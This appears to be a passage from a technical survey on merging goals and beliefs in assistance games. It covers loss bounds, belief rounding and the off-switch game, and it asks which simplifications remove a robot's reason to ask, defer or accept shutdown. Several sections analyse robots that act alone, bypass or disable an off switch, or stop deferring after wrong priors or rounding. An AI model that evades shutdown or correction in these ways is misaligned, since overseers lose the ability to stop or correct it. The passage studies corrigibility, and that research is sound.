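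This bound always held in 100 random 20-state MDPs at each of nine discount factors, while an older measure of similarity between MDPs failed to bound the loss. Tao and colleagues also halved the earlier bound on how far the optimal values can change when each state takes on the rewards and transitions of a representative.

When the goal is hidden, however, the distance can be too small. Goals 1 and 5 in the five-goal table are bisimilar, so the distance between them is zero, but they are not safe to merge. Adding the user's last signal to the state does not help, because two states that differ only in that signal also have distance zero, so moving probability between them adds nothing to the distance.

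A cruder formula avoids this mistake. Tao and colleagues show that the distance between matching states is at most

1/(1 − γ) · max over s, a of [ |R₁(s, a) − R₂(s, a)| + γR̄/(1 − γ) · TV ]

where TV is the total variation between the next-state distributions and R̄ is the largest reward difference between any state of one MDP and any state of the other. These are the two terms of the basic bound again. With the user's last action in the state, TV counts every difference in the user's signals, whether or not it affects the world. But if the designer puts this formula into the bound on loss, the result contains an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ). For ε = η = 0.01, R̄ = 1 and γ = 0.9, it allows a loss of 20, twice what the robot could earn, where the direct argument gives 2.2.

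### Jobs without discounting

All these bounds have 1 − γ in the denominator, so they become infinite as γ approaches 1. If the job lasts a fixed number of steps H, the argument with two runs still works without discounting and gives

loss ≤ 2[εH + ηD · H(H + 1)/2]

With ten steps, D = 1 and both errors at 0.01, this is 1.3 out of a possible 10.

If the job has no fixed end, even the distance between two states may be infinite. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (Zurek, Chen and Hanna, 2026) defines this distance as the value of a game between two players, a challenger and a matcher. The challenger picks an action in one state. The matcher picks an action in the other and decides how to pair the random outcomes of the two actions. The challenger scores the difference between the two rewards, and play continues from the next pair of states. If both states in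 a pair are the same, the matcher can keep them the same from then on, and the challenger scores nothing more.

In one version, the matcher must copy the challenger's action. If, for every two states and every action they share, taking that action in both leads to the same next state with probability at least α under the best pairing, the distance is at most the largest reward difference divided by α. Zurek and colleagues also prove that the distance can be infinite even if every state is reachable from every other. In their example, the states form a ring and an agent can only stay or move one way round it, so the challenger can avoid the matcher forever.

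Goals raise a harder problem because the true goal never changes. If we treat pairs (s, θ) as the states, a copy with goal θ can never reach the same state as a copy with goal θ′. We also need the version with copied actions, because a robot that does not know the goal cannot choose a different action for each goal. Two goals are then infinitely far apart whenever the challenger can keep returning to a state where their rewards differ. The distance stays finite if the difference stops mattering, as it does for soup in a bowl and soup in a mug once the robot has served the soup.

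For endless jobs, average reward per step is a more sensible measure. Zurek and colleagues bound the loss in average reward by 16Kε when the merged states have optimal relative values and action values within ε of each other, where K is the number of planning steps needed to halve any initial error. Their theorem assumes that the best average reward is the same from every state. Hidden goals usually break this assumption, because some users are easier to please than others. If users with the merged goals behave identically, the two-run argument bounds the loss by 2ε per step. If their behaviour differs at all, the argument may give no useful bound, because the two runs may be almost certain to diverge over a long enough time.

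### Other summaries, and a user who adapts

Instead of sorting goals into classes, an assistant might keep some other summary of what it has seen, such as the memory of a neural network. Subramanian and colleagues gave conditions for such summaries in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observed Systems* (2022), which *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) cites among several works on the subject. An approximate information state is a summary that predicts the next reward and its own next value nearly as well as the full history does. The predicted reward must be within ε of the prediction from the full history, and the predicted distribution of the summary's next value must be within some distance of the true one.

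If we use total variation for that distance and call the limit η, each step of planning adds an error of at most ε + γηD/(1 − γ), so the loss is at most

2[ε/(1 − γ) + γηD/(1 − γ)²]

The form is the same as for merged goals, but the condition applies to any summary, however it was obtained. It also shows why the mean is a poor summary in the office-supplies game. After a question that reveals θ, a mean of 0.5 stays at 0.5 if the robot was already certain that θ = 0.5, but moves to 0.1 or 0.9 if the robot's belief was split between those values. The two distributions of the new mean do not overlap, so any single prediction based on the old mean is off by at least one half in total variation for one of them.

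Sometimes a designer knows which outcomes are possible but not how probable they are. For this case, *Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time-Horizon* (2023) compares the set of costs and next summaries that are possible given the full history with the set that is possible given only the current summary. The two sets must be within ε in Hausdorff distance, which is the farthest that any member of either set lies from the nearest member of the other. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) proves that planning with such a summary has bounded worst-case loss, though its learning example is a toy problem.

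All of this treats the user as part of the environment. Sandholm and Singh, in *Lossy Stochastic Game Abstraction with Bounds* (2012), gave the first algorithms for simplifying a game between several players with a guarantee on the result. They allow reward errors of ε_R and transition errors of ε_T, and let W_j be the largest value in the simplified game with j steps left. With k steps left, the value of any set of strategies changes by at most

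f_k = k · ε_R + ε_T · Σ_{j<k} W_j

If the players follow an equilibrium of the simplified game, no player can gain more than 2k · f_k in the original game by changing only their own strategy. This bound grows with the cube of the number of steps. With ten steps, rewards between 0 and 1, and both errors at 0.01, the bound is 11, which is more than the total reward any player could get. Sandholm and Singh expected the actual gain to be far smaller but had not yet measured it. They also proved that finding the smallest simplification within a given error is NP-complete, even for two players and a single step.

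A more detailed model of a game does not always give a better result. In an example from the same paper, an attacker strikes A or B, and a defender guards A, guards B or stands between them. If the model leaves out the attacker's option to strike B, the defender guards A and the real attacker strikes B. If the model also leaves out the defender's option to guard A, the defender stands between the two, which is an optimal choice in the real game. The coarser model gives the better result because the real attacker is not limited to the actions in either model.

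A user and an assistant share a reward, so we can compare the best pairs of policies directly. Start with the best pair for the full game. In the merged game the human knows only the class, but can draw a goal at random from it, in proportion to the prior, and act as a user with that goal would. The robot sees the same behaviour with the same probabilities as before, and the reward changes by at most ε per step. Taking a pair of policies from the merged game back to the full one changes the reward by at most ε per step again. The best pair for the merged game therefore loses at most

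2ε/(1 − γ)

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 0.2, and it contains no term for behaviour. But it relies on users following their half of the merged plan. If they do not, the human policy differs from the one in the robot's model, and the term with η must be added back.

### Rounding the belief

A designer can keep all the goals and merge similar beliefs instead. If the assistant gives two goals probabilities of 0.503 and 0.497, it can probably plan as if the goals were equally likely. *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (Arumugam and Singh, 2022) analyses this method for Bayes-adaptive MDPs, in which an agent faces one of a finite list of MDPs but does not know which. It assumes known rewards between 0 and 1 and unknown transition probabilities. An assistant has unknown transition probabilities too, because the hidden goal determines how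 the user will respond.

The method uses a δ-cover, a finite set of beliefs chosen so that every possible belief is within total variation δ of at least one of them. Arumugam and Singh take the smallest cover that includes every belief in which the agent is certain. The planner computes values only for the beliefs in the cover. When the robot acts, it updates its exact belief by Bayes' rule and rounds only when it looks ahead. For each possible outcome of each action, it looks up the value of the covered belief nearest to the one it would then hold.

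For a task of H steps, the values computed at step h are wrong by at most 2δ(H − h)(H − h + 1), and the robot's loss from then on is at most

4δ(H − h)(H − h + 1)²

At the first step of a ten-step task, the bound is 3,600δ. The robot's total reward is at most 10, so the bound is informative only if δ is below 1/360.

The proof of the value bound assumes that two beliefs that round to the same point will still do so after an update. This can fail because strong evidence can widen a small difference between them. If one belief gives a goal a probability of 0.01 and another gives it 0.02, evidence that favours the goal by 100 to 1 raises these to about 0.50 and 0.67.

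The bounds still hold because the value of any fixed policy is an average over the goals, weighted by the belief. Moving the belief by 2δ changes this average by at most 2δ times the range of the values, and the same holds for the value of the best policy. This argument also halves the bound on the error in the values, to δ(H − h)(H − h + 1). Adding up the errors at each step, instead of counting the largest error every time, gives a loss of at most 480δ for the ten-step task.

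In an assistance game the rewards are also unknown. Two beliefs that round to the same point are at most 2δ apart, so with rewards between 0 and 1, an action's expected reward differs by at most 2δ between them. This increases the error in the values by at most 2δ per remaining step, or 4δ by the paper's looser counting. The published formula for the loss then becomes 4δ(H − h + 1)²(H − h + 2). The table gives the results for ten steps.

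| | Limit on the loss | Informative if δ is below |
|---|---|---|
| Known rewards, published bound | 3,600δ | 1/360 |
| Unknown rewards, same counting | 4,400δ | 1/440 |
| Known rewards, errors added step by step | 480δ | 1/48 |
| Unknown rewards, errors added step by step | 660δ | 1/66 |

Even the loosest of these values of δ can require a large cover. With two goals, a belief is a single number, and 181 beliefs are enough for δ = 1/360. With six goals, a belief has five free dimensions, and comparing volumes shows that any cover for δ = 1/360 needs at least 24 billion beliefs. For δ = 1/66, the lower bound is still about 5 million. Finding the smallest cover is NP-hard, although approximate methods exist. A robot that always starts from the same prior may reach only a small part of the belief space, so it may need far fewer beliefs in practice.

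The guarantee does not cover a robot that stores the rounded belief and updates from it. Suppose the robot considers two goals, starts at 0.5 and rounds to the nearest tenth. Each user action favours the first goal by a ratio of 1.1. The first action moves the belief to 0.524, which the robot rounds back to 0.5, and the same happens with every later action. After 30 actions the belief is still 0.5, whereas exact updating would have raised it to 0.95. Arumugam and Singh describe a similar failure in the simplified planning problem, where no single step is informative enough to change the starting belief. In other problems, rounding helps the planner by turning near-certainty into certainty, which leaves only an ordinary MDP to solve.

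### When wrong help does little harm

Some assistants have a much better guarantee, which doesn't depend on the largest reward or the length of the task. Fern and colleagues' entropy limit on wrong offers is one example. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) shows that the same entropy also limits the regret of an assistant that looks only at the present step. Regret is the reward the assistant gives up relative to one that knows the goal. The result assumes that the user accepts the assistant's action if it helps and can easily ignore it otherwise.

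The reason is easiest to see if each goal fixes what the user will do next. The assistant offers the action whose matching goals have the largest total probability. If the offer is wrong, the user takes a different action, which rules out every goal that doesn't match it. The goals that remain had at most half of the total probability, because otherwise the assistant would have offered that action. Each mistake therefore at least halves the total prior probability of the remaining goals, which never falls below the prior probability of the true goal, P(θ). So the assistant can make at most log₂(1/P(θ)) mistakes, and the average of this bound, weighted by the prior, is the entropy.

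Suppose one goal has a probability of 0.9 and 1,023 others share the rest equally. The entropy is about 1.5 bits, so the assistant makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average, though a user with a rare goal might see as many as 13. A variant by Fern and Tadepalli limits the regret to the logarithm of the number of goals, whatever their probabilities. By the same halving argument, an assistant that treats all 1,024 goals as equally likely makes at most ten mistakes for any user.

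These guarantees hold even with short-sighted planning and crude probabilities because a wrong offer does almost no harm and the user's next action corrects the assistant. If an assistant shreds papers, the user's next action doesn't correct it in this way, and the argument doesn't show how much harm its mistakes do.

### Why the bounds are so loose

The five-goal table shows how far a bound can exceed the actual loss. Merging goals 1, 2 and 5 because they have the same rewards lowers the robot's reward by 0.09 on average after four signals. The largest error in the chance of a signal is 0.4, for goal 5, and the largest reward is 4. For one decision after four signals, the basic argument gives a bound of 2 × 4 × 0.4 × 4 = 12.8, more than three times the largest reward.

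Much of the excess comes from applying the worst figures to every goal. Goals 3 and 4 have no error, and the rewards under goals 1, 2 and 5 range only from 0 to 1. Using each goal's own figures, and not counting the same parting twice, lowers the limit to 0.82. Comparing the merged model with the class as a whole, so that errors in opposite directions partly cancel, lowers it to 0.31. The rest of the gap arises because most of the remaining errors do not change which action the robot chooses.

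The bound includes the largest possible reward because it must hold whatever happens after the user does something unexpected. The user's action might change the colour of a bowl or destroy the only copy of a document, and η is the same in both cases. In the shredding example, one goal gives a reward of −100, so D is 101 for the whole game. With η = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the behaviour term alone allows a loss of 202, even if the designer has merged only goals that differ on minor matters.

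The designer can replace D with the range of rewards within each class and weight the result by the class's probability. If a class has rewards between 0.9 and 1, the same η then contributes at most 0.2. A class that contains the goal with −100 keeps its large range, as it should, because the robot could do real damage by misreading that user. Dividing all the rewards by 100 would shrink the bound, but it would also shrink the rewards at stake by the same factor.

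The bounds also leave out the decision margin, which is the difference in expected value between the best action and the next best. If the merged model gives every action a value within e of the true one, and the merged model's margin is above 2e, the robot chooses the right action and loses nothing. Suppose a designer in the office-supplies game treats users with θ = 0.7 and θ = 0.8 as if both had θ = 0.75. The values of the batches are wrong by up to 4.5, so the bound on the loss from a single decision is 9. But the merged model values 90 paperclips at 67.5 and the mixed batch at 50. This margin of 17.5 is above 9, so a robot that knows it is helping one of these two users is right to make 90 paperclips for either.

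## Which mergers remove the reasons to ask, defer or accept shutdown?

A robot that maximises expected reward has a reason to let its user stop it only if it thinks that its plan might be bad and that the user would know if it were. Merging goals under which the plan is good with goals under which it is bad removes that reason. The merger may cause only a tiny expected loss according to the robot's own probabilities, but an off switch is most useful when those probabilities are wrong.

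### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses an assistance game with a single round. A robot has a plan worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can carry out the plan without asking the human, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the plan and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

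Let G = E[max(U, 0)] be the expected gain from the cases where the plan is good, and H = E[max(−U, 0)] the expected harm from the cases where it is bad. Acting at once earns G − H. If the human never makes a mistake, waiting earns G, because the human stops every bad plan. The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is therefore

G − max(G − H, 0) = min(G, H)

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to the theorem that free information never has negative value. The robot learns from the human's decision whether U is above or below zero. It would learn nothing from a switch that lightning set off at random, so it would have no reason to keep one working.

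Real humans make mistakes, and some make many. A car that drives an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot with no doubt about U has a reason to wait only if the human is perfectly rational. For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they calculated the advantage of waiting as

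σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets the plan go ahead, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the human overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term is large if the robot is unsure and the human's decisions follow U closely. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. A robot that stores only the mean sets σ to zero, so it counts the loss from the human's mistakes but ignores the benefit of the human's knowledge.

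### What the belief must keep

Beliefs about a user's goal are seldom normal distributions. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allowed any belief at all and reduced it to five statistics:

- p₊, the probability that U is at least zero.
- e₊ and e₋, the average of U when it is at least zero and when it is negative.
- r₊ and r₋, the probability that the human decides correctly in each of those cases.

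With p₋ = 1 − p₊, the value of waiting is

r₊ · p₊ · e₊ + (1 − r₋) · p₋ · e₋ = r₊G − (1 − r₋)H

The loss comes from bad plans that the human lets through, so it must be multiplied by the probability of that mistake, 1 − r₋. The printed theorem uses r₋ instead, although the proof has the right factor. The error would matter to anyone who programmed the formula, because for a human who is equally reliable in both cases, the printed version gives r(G − H). This is never more than the better of acting and switching off, so the robot would never gain by deferring.

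The corrected formula uses the probabilities and averages only through G and H, so G, H, r₊ and r₋ are enough to compute it. Waiting beats acting when r₋H > (1 − r₊)G, that is, when the harm the human would prevent exceeds the good the human would block by mistake.

Take a plan that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and a human who judges correctly 95% of the time. Then G is 6 and H is 4. Waiting is worth 0.95 × 6 − 0.05 × 4 = 5.5, and acting is worth 2. Now replace the belief with its mean. The robot treats the plan as worth 2 for certain, so G is 2 and H is 0. Waiting appears to be worth 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, and the robot acts alone. It gives up 3.5 on average. (The mean is enough for a robot that will learn nothing more, but here the human's decision is new evidence.)

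This robot should defer to anyone who is right more than 60% of the time if it uses its full belief, but if it keeps only the mean, it will calculate no gain from deferring even to a perfect human. Keeping the variance as well helps, but the robot would still underestimate the gain. A perfect human adds 4 to the value of this plan, and the robot would calculate only about 3.0 from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance.

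The formula also shows which mergers are harmless for a given plan. If the plan is worth 5 under one goal and 15 under an equally likely one, merging the two leaves G and H unchanged, and the reason to defer is also unchanged if the human is equally reliable under both. Merging goals under which the plan is worth +10 and −10 changes G and H. A merger that is harmless for one plan can be harmful for another, because the line between goals under which a plan is worth doing and the rest differs from plan to plan. Suppose the robot in the office-supplies game proposes 90 paperclips, and the human may veto this in favour of the mixed batch. Users with θ below 5/9 would use the veto. A robot that knows only that θ is above one half, and stores the mean of 0.75, values 90 paperclips at 17.5 more than the mixed batch and gives the veto no value. With a uniform belief over that range, a perfect human's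 veto would add 0.28.

A designer who looked only at expected reward would accept that small loss, but it is calculated from the robot's own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose a robot gives a plan a 99% chance of being worth +10 and a 1% chance of −10, and the human is right 99.5% of the time. Waiting for the human's decision is worth 9.85, and acting without it is worth 9.80. If the designer merges the two possibilities, the robot acts alone and, by its own estimate, loses 0.05. If the true chance of harm is 30%, it loses 2.95 each time.

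Wängberg and colleagues' reduction also requires the human's error rate to depend only on whether a plan is good or bad, not on how good or bad it is. Suppose half of the bad plans do 1 unit of harm and half do 100, and the human misses a tenth of the more harmful ones but none of the others. The harm that gets past the human then averages 5 units per bad plan. The five statistics include an error rate of 5% and an average harm of 50.5, which multiply to only about 2.5. A robot that faces such a human should store the expected harm that gets past the human, instead of multiplying the two averages.

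Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that Wängberg and colleagues represent a fallible human as someone who sometimes tries to minimise their own utility. The criticism of the psychology is fair, though the formula above uses only the chance of a wrong choice. Benavoli and colleagues rebuilt the game with a human who is rational within cognitive limits and a robot that learns the human's utility from stated preferences. They proved that the robot stays under such a human's supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about the utility. A standard neural network gives only a single best estimate, which is not enough.

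They also identify a merger that happens before any learning starts. Developers of language models usually ask people which of two answers is better, without letting them say that they can't compare the two. People forced to choose may choose differently on different days, which looks to the robot like unreliability. Suppose a human can't compare the options in four out of five questions and answers those by coin flip, but is right 95% of the time on the rest. The measured reliability is 59%, just below the 60% the robot needs to defer in the central example, so it would stop deferring even on questions that this human answers well.

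### Rounding away a rare disaster

To shorten a belief, designers often drop the least likely goals. For example, suppose a plan is worth 1 with probability 0.999 and −2,000 with probability 0.001, and the human again judges correctly 95% of the time. The table shows the value the robot would calculate for each option and the actual value of the option it would then choose.

| What the robot stores | Act | Switch off | Wait | Actual reward |
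|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full belief | −1.00 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| The mean | −1.00 | 0 | −0.05 | 0 |
| The belief with the disaster rounded to zero | 1.00 | 0 | 0.95 | −1.00 |

Taking the mean works better than rounding here because the disaster still lowers the mean, which makes the robot useless but not dangerous. Rounding removes the disaster altogether, so the robot acts alone and prefers not to ask.

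A designer can check whether dropping some goals is safe. If the dropped goals have total probability q, and D is the range of the rewards, dropping them changes the value of each option by at most qD. The robot's choice therefore stays the same if its best option beats the next best by more than 2qD in the smaller model. In this example the margin is 0.05 and 2qD is about 4, so the check fails. A fixed cut-off on probability alone, such as the 0.02 that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used, does not account for D.

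Some designers want more caution than expected reward provides, so they design the robot to do well even if the worst plausible goal is the true one. The tail of the belief matters even more for such a robot. In the example above, acting is worth about −39 when averaged over the worst 5% of the belief, but 1 after rounding. The drawback of this caution is that waiting is worth about −1.1 by the same measure, so the robot would switch itself off.

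*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind. It trains many neural networks on the same rewards, from different starting points, and treats each as a guess about the true reward function. It repeatedly draws N of them at random and improves its policy against the average of the k that give the policy the lowest value. With k = N it maximises average reward, and with k = 1 and a large N it prepares for the worst case. If the designer replaced the networks with their average, all N draws would be the same and k would make no difference.

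The first test used pictures of handwritten digits. Naming the digit correctly earned 1, a wrong answer earned 0, and an eleventh action, which can be thought of as asking for help, always earned 0.25. After training, the system was shown pictures of clothing for the first time. When it planned for one picture at a time with k = 1 and N = 20, it chose the help action on 89% of them, 46 times as often as the baseline, which planned with a single network. It chose the help action on 68% of letters, and the exceptions were letters like "o" and "s" that resemble digits. On the familiar digits, it chose the help action less than 2% of the time.

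In a driving game, the system saw obstacles only beside the road during training and then encountered them on the road. Versions that maximised average reward drove at nearly full speed. The more cautious versions slowed down and hit fewer obstacles, because some of the networks predicted that a collision on the road would be as bad as one beside it.

These tests are small, and the system was less cautious in other conditions. When it had to find one policy for all the clothing pictures together, it asked for help only 29% of the time. When it had trained on only 1% of the digits, a smaller k did not make it more cautious, because the networks had not yet learned that asking for help reliably earns a reward. In a 2021 version of the paper, Mohammedalamen and colleagues noted that a robust objective produces cautious behaviour only with a suitable belief. Sampling can also miss improbable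 goals. Twenty draws would include a goal with probability 0.001 only about 2% of the time, and an even chance of including it takes 693 draws.

### When the user's actions cannot change the robot's mind

A robot may keep every possible human goal in its model and still be impossible to correct if it infers too little from the human's actions. This happens in the block-building game of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, where the robot starts with probability b for the first shape, because it interprets the user's moves literally, as those of someone building alone. It expects a user who wants the first shape to place a block at the side with probability 1, and a user who wants the second to do so with probability 1/2, since that user could equally put it on top. A side block can therefore raise the probability of the first shape from b only to b / [b + (1 − b)/2] = 2b/(1 + b), so the user cannot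 correct the robot if b is below 1/3.

More generally, suppose the true goal has k best moves, all of which are also among the m best moves for a rival goal. The ceiling on the robot's belief in the true goal becomes mb/(mb + k(1 − b)), so the user cannot raise that belief above one half if b is below k/(k + m). If the two goals have the same best moves, a literal robot learns nothing from the user's choice, and a designer who trusted the literal model would merge the goals.

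Lazarski and Fernández Fisac remove the ceiling by having the robot expect to be taught. The robot imagines a user who thinks about how a literal robot would respond. If this user wants the second shape, both moves are equally good for building it, but only a block on top rules out the first shape, so the user places the block there. A robot that reasons this way therefore becomes certain of the first shape when it sees a block at the side, for any b above zero. The paper proves that one round of such reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies in any assistance game where every goal has its own distinct moves and the user gives up no reward by choosing them.

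The proof assumes a perfectly rational user. If the imagined literal robot hardly ever makes random errors, the advantage of teaching becomes very small, and even a slightly noisy user may not act on it. A robot designed for users who teach can also do much worse than the literal robot if users do not teach at all. If a user who wants the second shape picks the side or the top by coin flip, the robot designed for teaching builds the wrong shape with probability (1 − b)/2. The literal robot always builds the second shape when b is below 1/3, so it is wrong with probability b. At b = 0.01, the error rates are 49.5% for the robot designed for teaching and 1% for the literal robot.

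Lazarski and Fernández Fisac defend the teaching model on different grounds. Whether or not it describes users accurately, it lets a user who knows the convention get either shape from any starting belief, whereas under the literal model some users can never get what they want. A designer who compares the models by average reward in recorded sessions could easily choose the literal model, even though it gives users less control.

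Neither model helps if the designer rounds b to zero, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero. If b is 0.01, one move by a teaching user is enough to change the robot's mind.

### Storing margins and declining to act

A summary that keeps only the best action for each goal leaves out the stakes, as the shredding example showed. In their position paper *Uncertainty-Aware Policy-Preserving Abstractions with Abstention for One-Shot Decisions*, Tanwisuth and Leja (2025) propose storing the stakes too, by representing each situation by its best actions and their decision margins. The system would abstain when the margin is small and leave the decision to someone else.

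This works best for a robot that is unsure of its user's goal if it stores a margin for each goal. The user who slightly prefers to keep the papers has a margin of 0.1 and the user who needs them has a margin of 101, so the robot would no longer merge the two. With only two options, the best action and its margin determine the whole difference in value, and the robot can calculate G and H from them. With three options, they can leave out how much worse the third option is. In the office-supplies game, a user with θ = 0.6 has a margin of 4 between 90 paperclips and the mixed batch, but would lose 18 if the robot made staples.

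A margin calculated after averaging over the goals is a poor guide to when to abstain. In the central example that margin is 2, and deferring adds 3.5. If the plan is certain to be worth 2, the margin is still 2, but deferring to the same human loses 0.1. Deferring can also be worthwhile when the margin is large. If every value in the central example is multiplied by 100, the margin is 200 and deferring adds 350. The margin can even be zero when asking is pointless, as when a user likes soup equally well in a bowl or a mug.

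Tanwisuth and Leja name three difficulties and leave them open:

- Computing margins may take too long when there are many possible actions, and it is unclear what structure would make it feasible.
- A system has to learn which situations need which margins without seeing the true rewards or the cost of deferring.
- Someone has to set the threshold for abstaining, although people may be unsure, or disagree, about how bad an error is compared with an unnecessary question.

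Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, make progress on the second of these in a different setting. Their system learns from past data which of two treatments to give each patient, and it may decline to choose. If it declines, it earns the average outcome of the two treatments plus a fixed bonus p. Declining is therefore better than either treatment whenever their expected outcomes differ by less than 2p, so the bonus acts as an artificial margin.

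The algorithm splits the data in half. On the first half, it finds the best-performing policy and all others that perform almost as well. It changes these policies to abstain wherever they disagree with the best one, then uses the second half to pick the best of the changed policies. With n patients, the system's shortfall against the best policy that always chooses is at most proportional to 1/n, apart from a logarithmic factor. Without the bonus, the bound shrinks only as 1/√n. A hundred times as much data therefore shrinks the first bound by a factor of nearly 100 and the second by a factor of about 10.

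The algorithm never estimates how much the treatments differ for each patient, which can be much harder than learning whom to treat. It abstains where good policies differ. An assistant could similarly keep several plausible goals and defer where they call for different actions. But the proof does not carry over, because it requires data in which similar patients received both treatments and assumes that the value of abstaining is known. In the central example, the average value of acting and switching off is 1 and deferring is worth 5.5, which corresponds to a bonus of 4.5. A robot can calculate that bonus only if it knows G, H and the human's reliability. The designer must still choose the threshold that Tanwisuth and Leja worry about, here called p.

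### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything relevant to the decision. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025), drop this assumption. In one of their examples, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant writes code that suits one version or the other and sees which, but the human does not. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

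| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average reward of 1. The best pair of policies gives an average of 7/4. In that pair, the assistant runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code, so the human can infer from a question that the code is modern. Maximising expected reward can therefore mean bypassing the off switch, even when the human is perfectly rational.

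A designer can't assume that a coarser summary makes an assistant more deferential. It does in this game, where an assistant that cannot distinguish legacy from modern code does best to wait every time, and the pair earns 1. But Garber and colleagues proved that in other games an assistant with less information waits less often. They also proved that giving the human more information can make the assistant wait less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits if the human sees only the first digit of the version number, but acts alone half the time if the human sees the whole number.

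If the assistant's observations add nothing to what the human already knows, some optimal pair of policies has the assistant always defer by waiting. An assistant can meet this condition by telling the human everything it has observed. In the file example, the human would then agree only to the two compatible combinations, and the human and assistant would together earn 2, more than under either policy above. To report this way, the assistant must keep the distinctions that the human needs, even if it could merge them for its own planning. A partial report may not be enough, since Garber and colleagues found games in which an assistant that can send a few more messages defers less.

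Their theorems assume that asking carries no penalty, as in the original game. In the central example, the robot should still ask if the penalty is less than 3.5, but when a robot can ask about a thousand small decisions a day, many of those questions will not be worth the human's time.

### After the assistant has learned all it can

As an assistant learns about its user, it becomes less uncertain and has less reason to defer. This objection to assistance games is called the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a reply by Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which favours assistance games as an approach to AI safety. If deference ends anyway, it might seem pointless to ask which mergers end it early.

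When good and bad plans have equal stakes, as in the central example, the robot should defer only if the human is more likely to be right than the robot's own best guess. If the human is right 95% of the time, the robot stops deferring once it is more than 95% sure that the plan is good. A robot that starts out 60% sure will pass that threshold after seeing evidence that favours the plan by 13 to 1.

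The robot may also have a reason to avoid shutdown before it has learned anything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information about U may disable the switch, learn, and then decide. In the central example, a robot that could find out U for itself would get 6 this way and 5.5 by waiting for the human. *The Veto Variable* (2026) counts the lack of such a source as a third condition for deference, along with the robot's uncertainty being well calibrated and the human being rational enough.

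Defenders of assistance games can answer that a robot which stops deferring at the right time does its user no harm. This is correct if the true goal was among the candidates and the robot's model of the human was right. If the robot is 97% sure that a plan is good, and such plans are good 97% of the time, acting earns 9.4 and deferring to a human who is right 95% of the time earns 9.2, so the user should want it to act. Critics want an off switch for cases where the designer got the candidate goals or the model of the human wrong. *The Veto Variable* cites an argument by Ryan Carey that a robot with a wrong prior about the human's values or rationality can resist correction even within the framework that should prevent this.

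Mergers are one way to create a wrong prior. Suppose a robot gives a plan a 1% chance of being worth −10 and a 99% chance of being worth +10. It acts alone, and the human, who is right 95% of the time, objects. The objection is 19 times as likely if the plan is bad, so the chance that it is bad rises to 16%, and next time the robot will wait. After a second independent objection, the chance is 78%. If the designer had rounded the 1% to zero, the robot would attribute every objection to human error, however many there were. Both robots start out ready to act alone, and both might end up certain about the goal, but only the first can learn from objections that it is making a mistake.

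Making the robot artificially unsure is not a good substitute. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Extra uncertainty makes it defer more but lowers its value, and the drop is steeper when it has more actions to choose from.

Other researchers prefer not to base deference on uncertainty at all. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result applies only to an AI that already tries to maximise its user's utility, which nobody yet knows how to ensure, and proposes a way to alter any goal so that the AI accepts correction. Benavoli and colleagues would give shutdown instructions absolute priority over the task. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, scores an assistant on five objectives, weighted so that each always outweighs those after it: deference,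 keeping the off switch working, honesty, low impact and the task. Nayebi proved that in a single round of the partially observed game, the assistant's best policy is always to wait for the human, regardless of what each player knows or how often the human errs.

No merger of goals can remove this reason to wait, because the first objective rewards waiting regardless of what the user wants. But the assistant also waits for a toddler. In the file example, if the assistant is not allowed to describe its code, it earns 1 when it could have earned 7/4.

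The lower objectives still depend on a belief, though one about the state of the world. The second penalises any change in the expected chance that the off switch works. If a summary merges states where the switch works with states where it is broken, that expected chance stays the same whatever the robot does to the switch, so the penalty is always zero.

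## What if a discarded distinction begins to matter later?

Merging goals can be harmless at first and lead to worse actions later, even if the user's goal never changes. The merger is lossless only for a particular set of actions, a particular environment and a particular goal space. If the robot gets a new tool, moves to another building or meets a user who cares about something the designer left out, goals that it was right to merge may require different actions.

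### A new machine in the office

If the robot's only options are to make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, users with θ = 0.6 and θ = 1.0 both want the 90 paperclips. A robot that knows it is helping one of these two users gains nothing by finding out which. Suppose the office then buys a machine that makes 70 paperclips and 40 staples in one run, which is worth 40 + 30θ to the user.

| | 90 paperclips | 70 paperclips and 40 staples |
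|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.6 | 54 | 58 |
| θ = 1.0 | 90 | 70 |

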